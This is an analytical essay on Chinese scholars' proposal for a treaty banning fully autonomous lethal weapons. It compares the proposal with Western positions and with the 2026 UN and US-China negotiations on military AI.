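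If China and the United States were arming only out of fear, they could reassure each other by showing that their intentions were defensive. Xiao accepts the security dilemma as a description of their AI rivalry and calls rebuilding basic trust the only viable way forward. If Qi is right, trust wouldn't be enough, since a country that wants an advantage will keep looking for one even when it feels safe. The two countries could still agree on narrower measures, such as a channel for checking whether a strange event involving AI is real or faked.

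Other Chinese scholars think a military view of the rivalry leaves out too much. Cai Cuihong, in *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* ("Beyond the 'Thucydides trap'?"), argues that shared supply chains, common risks and ties between technical communities restrain the two countries even as AI sharpens their competition. Qi's *超越二元论* (2025) ("Beyond dualism") sorts relations between countries over AI by how serious the risks are and how easy they are to identify. Qi adds that two countries often disagree about how serious a risk is, which makes one keener to cooperate than the other.

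Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy") that comparing AI with nuclear weapons hides differences between the technologies, and that Cold War thinking leaves out everyone except the two largest powers. Long and his co-authors rely on both comparisons. Zhu and Long apply a concept that strategists invented for nuclear deterrence to autonomous weapons, and Long and Xu base their warning about failed treaties on a missile agreement between Washington and Moscow. The nuclear comparison is reasonable when the question is whether AI could expose a country's nuclear missiles. It is much less useful for cheap drones that dozens of armies can buy, because there is no pair of rivals whose fear of retaliation would keep the peace.

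## Where the proposal differs from Western ones

Western governments and campaigners disagree with each other about autonomous weapons at least as much as they disagree with Long and Xu. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and the Red Cross want a treaty that covers many more weapons than Long and Xu would ban. The United States has resisted any binding treaty, so Long and Xu are closer to the campaigners on that question than it is.

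### The Western proposals

Scharre sets out four options near the end of *Army of None*. As Zhu and Long summarise them, states could ban fully autonomous weapons, ban autonomous weapons that target people, write a code of conduct, or agree on a general principle about the role of human judgement in war.

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2012 by demanding a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The treaty would prohibit weapons that people can't control in this sense and weapons that target people, and it would regulate the rest.

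Since 2021 the Red Cross has also asked for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects their users can't adequately understand or predict, and another on those that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the kind of target, the area and the length of time, with a person able to step in. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for much the same two bans in November 2026.

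The United States prefers national rules. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, but the directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. Also in 2023, the United States launched a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, a non-binding list of good practices. More than fifty states have endorsed it, but China has not.

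### What Long took from Scharre

Long and Xu's treaty would ban fully autonomous lethal weapons because a human must decide on every lethal attack. The ban looks like Scharre's first option, and the reason for it looks like his fourth. Like them, Scharre argues that the laws of war bind people and not machines.

Their main complaint about the four options is that Scharre lists them without developing them. In the 2020 paper, Long and Xu partly fill that gap by choosing one option and proposing a forum for it, nuclear weapons as a starting point, and a rule about who is responsible for an attack.

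Zhu and Long accuse Scharre's book of American bias. Besides the passages on "rogue states" and Chinese surveillance, they object that Scharre uses the Japanese name for the Diaoyu (Senkaku) islands, which both China and Japan claim, without mentioning the dispute. They also reject his statement that Russia uses bots to spread disinformation and undermine Western democracies. They call such claims unobjective but offer no evidence against them, and they praise Scharre for looking beyond American interests. None of their political objections concerns his definitions or his options for arms control, so Long could dislike the book's politics and still build on its framework.

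### How much to ban

The practical case for Long and Xu's narrow ban is that military powers might sign it. Campaigners can answer that a ban on weapons nobody wants wouldn't protect anyone.

Scharre's second option, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, would also spare the weapons that armies value most. Aegis fires at missiles and aircraft, and the Harpy attacks radars. Armies also need a machine's speed much more against missiles than against people on foot. This was a good argument when Scharre made his list, but the war in Ukraine has weakened it. Cheap drones now hunt individual soldiers, and jamming gives both armies a reason to let a drone finish its attack without a pilot. Activists say drones able to strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

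Whether people need special protection from these weapons is partly a moral question, and Zhu and Long think Scharre's discussion of it is the best part of his book. Some of that discussion is about consequences. A soldier might pity a little girl acting as a lookout for the Taliban and hold fire, while a machine would shoot. Scharre cites the philosopher Michael Walzer on "naked soldier" moments, in which soldiers spare an enemy out of sympathy. People may also kill more readily if a machine relieves them of the guilt. But machines don't torture prisoners, commit rape or take revenge, and they may hit their targets more precisely than people.

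Other critics object to killing by machine whatever its results. The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that an algorithm's decision to kill is arbitrary, because nobody has deliberated over it, and so violates human dignity. Scharre replies that no law or military tradition has ever guaranteed an enemy a dignified death, and that being torn apart by a bomb is no better than being killed by an autonomous weapon. That is a good answer if dignity depends on how a person dies, but it is less convincing against Asaro's point that somebody should have thought about whether to kill this person.

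If deliberation and mercy matter, Long and Xu's ban leaves a serious gap by omitting supervised weapons and weapons that need a human's approval but get it automatically. According to a summary of a Guardian report in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), investigative journalists have found that the US military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One person would have 3.6 seconds for each, though a large staff could take several minutes. The campaign's word "meaningful" is meant to address this problem, but nobody has agreed how much time or information makes control meaningful, whereas a total absence of human control is a simpler test.

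Evidence on civilian deaths could settle the part of this dispute that is about consequences, but it would not answer Asaro's argument, which does not depend on consequences. To gather that evidence, investigators would have to compare attacks by weapons that choose human targets with similar attacks under human control, and armies would have to release the records.

In September 2026 nearly 130 countries in the expert group agreed on a text defining LAWS, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This reduces the first obstacle on Long and Xu's list, but states would still have to decide which of the weapons it covers to ban. It would help if each government applied the text to weapons already in service, beginning with the Harpy.

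### Whether the rules should bind

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of armed conflict already covers these weapons. National rules are also quicker to write and update as the technology develops, and a non-binding declaration doesn't need the consent of every military power. Supporters of a treaty answer that a new government can drop its predecessor's promises, and that under national rules each government judges its own conduct. Long and Xu know from the INF Treaty that states can leave treaties too, but they still want binding rules.

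The record since 2023 doesn't suggest that great powers find non-binding texts easy to accept. China joined the call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in 2023, but declined to endorse the document from the second, in Seoul in 2024. Neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

Most states want to go further. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with China among the 11 that abstained. The campaign Stop Killer Robots reports the latest vote, from October 2026, in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. These resolutions aren't binding. The CCW could produce a binding protocol, but only by consensus.

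Its Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, showed how far the need for consensus can weaken a proposal. A plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week, and halfway through Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Løvold (2026) favours a treaty, but his *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* gives an unusually detailed account of how the wording then weakened. On Friday the draft called for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain. Overnight this became a protocol, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. By two on Saturday morning the text would have committed states only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly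 objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and an hour and a half later both had been removed.

The final mandate asks states to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the rules could be binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while activists told ABC News that it postponed the problem for two more years. Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering and thought the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. The United States still didn't want a binding treaty and proposed taking five years to settle a mandate.

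Bot Mutiny lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to have one, while Britain, France and Germany preferred a non-binding agreement. China's formal position fits Long and Xu's advice and reverses the usual picture of Western governments pressing China to accept rules. But China risked little by taking it, because under consensus a government that expects Russia to object can support a treaty without much chance of having to obey it.

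A better test would come if the treaty's supporters moved to a forum without a veto. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in the 1990s, after the CCW produced only partial restrictions, and China, Russia and the United States all stayed out of the resulting treaty. Long and Xu chose the CCW because the major military powers belong to it, and Zhu and Long note that such powers led most successful bans. The landmine treaty is a partial counterexample, since many countries gave up landmines without the great powers. But if a small country's large neighbour keeps autonomous weapons, the small country is unlikely to give them up just because another small country has.

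In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their commitment is close to where Long and Xu wanted to start, but it was a political statement with no means of checking compliance.

China's arms-control white paper of November 2025 treats AI, along with outer space and cyberspace, as a field that needs international rules. In May 2026 Xi and Donald Trump agreed that their governments would discuss AI, which People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) presents as useful to both countries. In September the two governments formally established the dialogue, with a round due in November, and agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White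 House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the CCW conference was still in session. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

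As Bessent worded it, the promise requires much less than Long and Xu do. A general could order an operation and leave thousands of separate attacks to machines, including some that nobody could recall, and the promise would still be kept because a human was involved in launching the operation.

### Development or only use

Long and Xu want to ban both the development and the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The campaign has long asked for this too, but the Chinese delegation did not in 2018.

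The case for banning development as well as use is that a government losing a war will be tempted to use any banned weapon it has in store. Its rivals know this, so they will want the weapon too. A ban on use alone would therefore leave states under pressure to compete, and competition makes the weapons more dangerous. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* warns that states in an AI race may cut testing short and field weapons before they understand them.

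The case against a ban on development is that nobody can be sure in advance what the research will produce. Scharre considers an "ethical governor", a program that would stop a weapon from making an unlawful attack. A ban might prevent anyone from finding out whether such a program could work. Armies also need to study autonomous weapons to defend themselves against them. The American directive tries to deal with this by reviewing individual projects before development starts, which lets a government stop a bad one without giving up the whole field, though other countries have no say in the review.

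The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can ban development without ending research. It forbids states to develop chemical weapons but lets them handle small amounts of dangerous chemicals for protective work, and it distinguishes the two mainly by purpose. Long and Xu need a similar rule for software. Evidence of purpose might include a project's written requirements, or trials in which the system attacks human-shaped dummies. A military laboratory could follow such a rule, but foreign inspectors would find it harder to enforce, because a program written for defence may need little change to be used for attack.

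If the negotiators produce a draft before 2028, this dispute will become a choice about its wording. China's delegation will have moved towards Long and Xu's position if it accepts the word "development", but their paper will remain stricter than their government's position if the delegation asks for "use" alone.

### Whether anyone could check

Most Western proposals involve less verification than Long and Xu ask for. The American reviews are internal, and the Political Declaration has no inspectors. The landmine treaty relies on annual reports from governments and on private groups that track the use of mines. Campaigners can reasonably say that the treaty has done a lot of good without the inspections that nuclear treaties require, though a mine is much easier to recognise than an autonomous drone.

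The Red Cross's limits would be somewhat easier to check than whether a human was in control. If a weapon may attack only radars, in one area, for an hour, investigators can compare those limits with what it hit, where and when, without having to read its software. This wouldn't reveal every violation, but it would produce evidence that people outside the army could examine.

Each weapon could also keep a sealed record of who approved an attack and when, which inspectors could open after a suspicious incident. This would expose fewer military secrets than searching a laboratory. A state could still refuse to hand over the record, or have other weapons that don't keep one.

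Before signing a treaty, governments could test whether inspectors can tell drones that need human approval to fire from similar drones that don't. Two armies could bring both kinds to a trial and let inspectors examine them. If the inspectors failed even with that access, Long and Xu's demand for binding verification would become an argument against any treaty, and they would have to choose between the demand and the treaty. If the inspectors succeeded, sceptical governments would lose one of their stronger excuses for not signing.

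### How Western analysts use his work

Jinghan Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* uses Long's work as a sample of Chinese opinion and doesn't discuss his treaty. It cites the 2021 article by Li and Long in a footnote, among articles that predict a third revolution in warfare.

Zeng's method helps explain why the arms-control papers don't appear. He searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" (智能) and "military" (军事) in the title, and the title of Xu and Long's 2019 paper on the UN talks contains neither word. Zeng also observes that people who write about military AI tend to believe in its potential. Anyone who knew Long only from this footnote would take him for another enthusiast and miss the papers in which he wants to restrict these weapons.

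The study is more useful for understanding where Long's ideas come from. Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. Zeng finds that Chinese strategists treat America as both a rival and a model, and concludes that good American practice, such as keeping humans in the loop on nuclear weapons, could influence China. Long, who draws on Scharre's work, is a fair example of this American influence.

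Western analysts of China's position on LAWS have been more suspicious. Kania reads the official definition as letting China support a ban while keeping its own weapons. The same reading could easily be applied to Long and Xu, whose advice to China would exempt almost any weapon that can be switched off, and it would mean that the humanitarian argument is mostly for show.

The other reading is that Long, Zhu and Xu are sincerely worried about these weapons. Zhu and Long write with feeling about machines that kill without pity, and they describe the loss of moral restraint as the most worrying result. Long and Xu also proposed a ban on development, which their government had not done and which would restrict the Chinese military's own work on autonomy. This proposal is better evidence of concern than any statement of principle, because a paper meant only to protect Chinese weapons would have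 left it out. The two motives are compatible, since a scholar at a military university may fear autonomous weapons and still not want his own country to be the only one without them.

Neither reading is strong evidence about official policy. China announced its narrow definition in April 2018, about two years before Long and Xu's proposal, so they may have been following their government on this point. Their paper does show that researchers at a Chinese military university could argue in print for a stricter ban than the one their diplomats had proposed. To show that they influenced policy, one would need to find Chinese officials adopting an idea that Long and Xu had put forward first, most obviously a ban on development.
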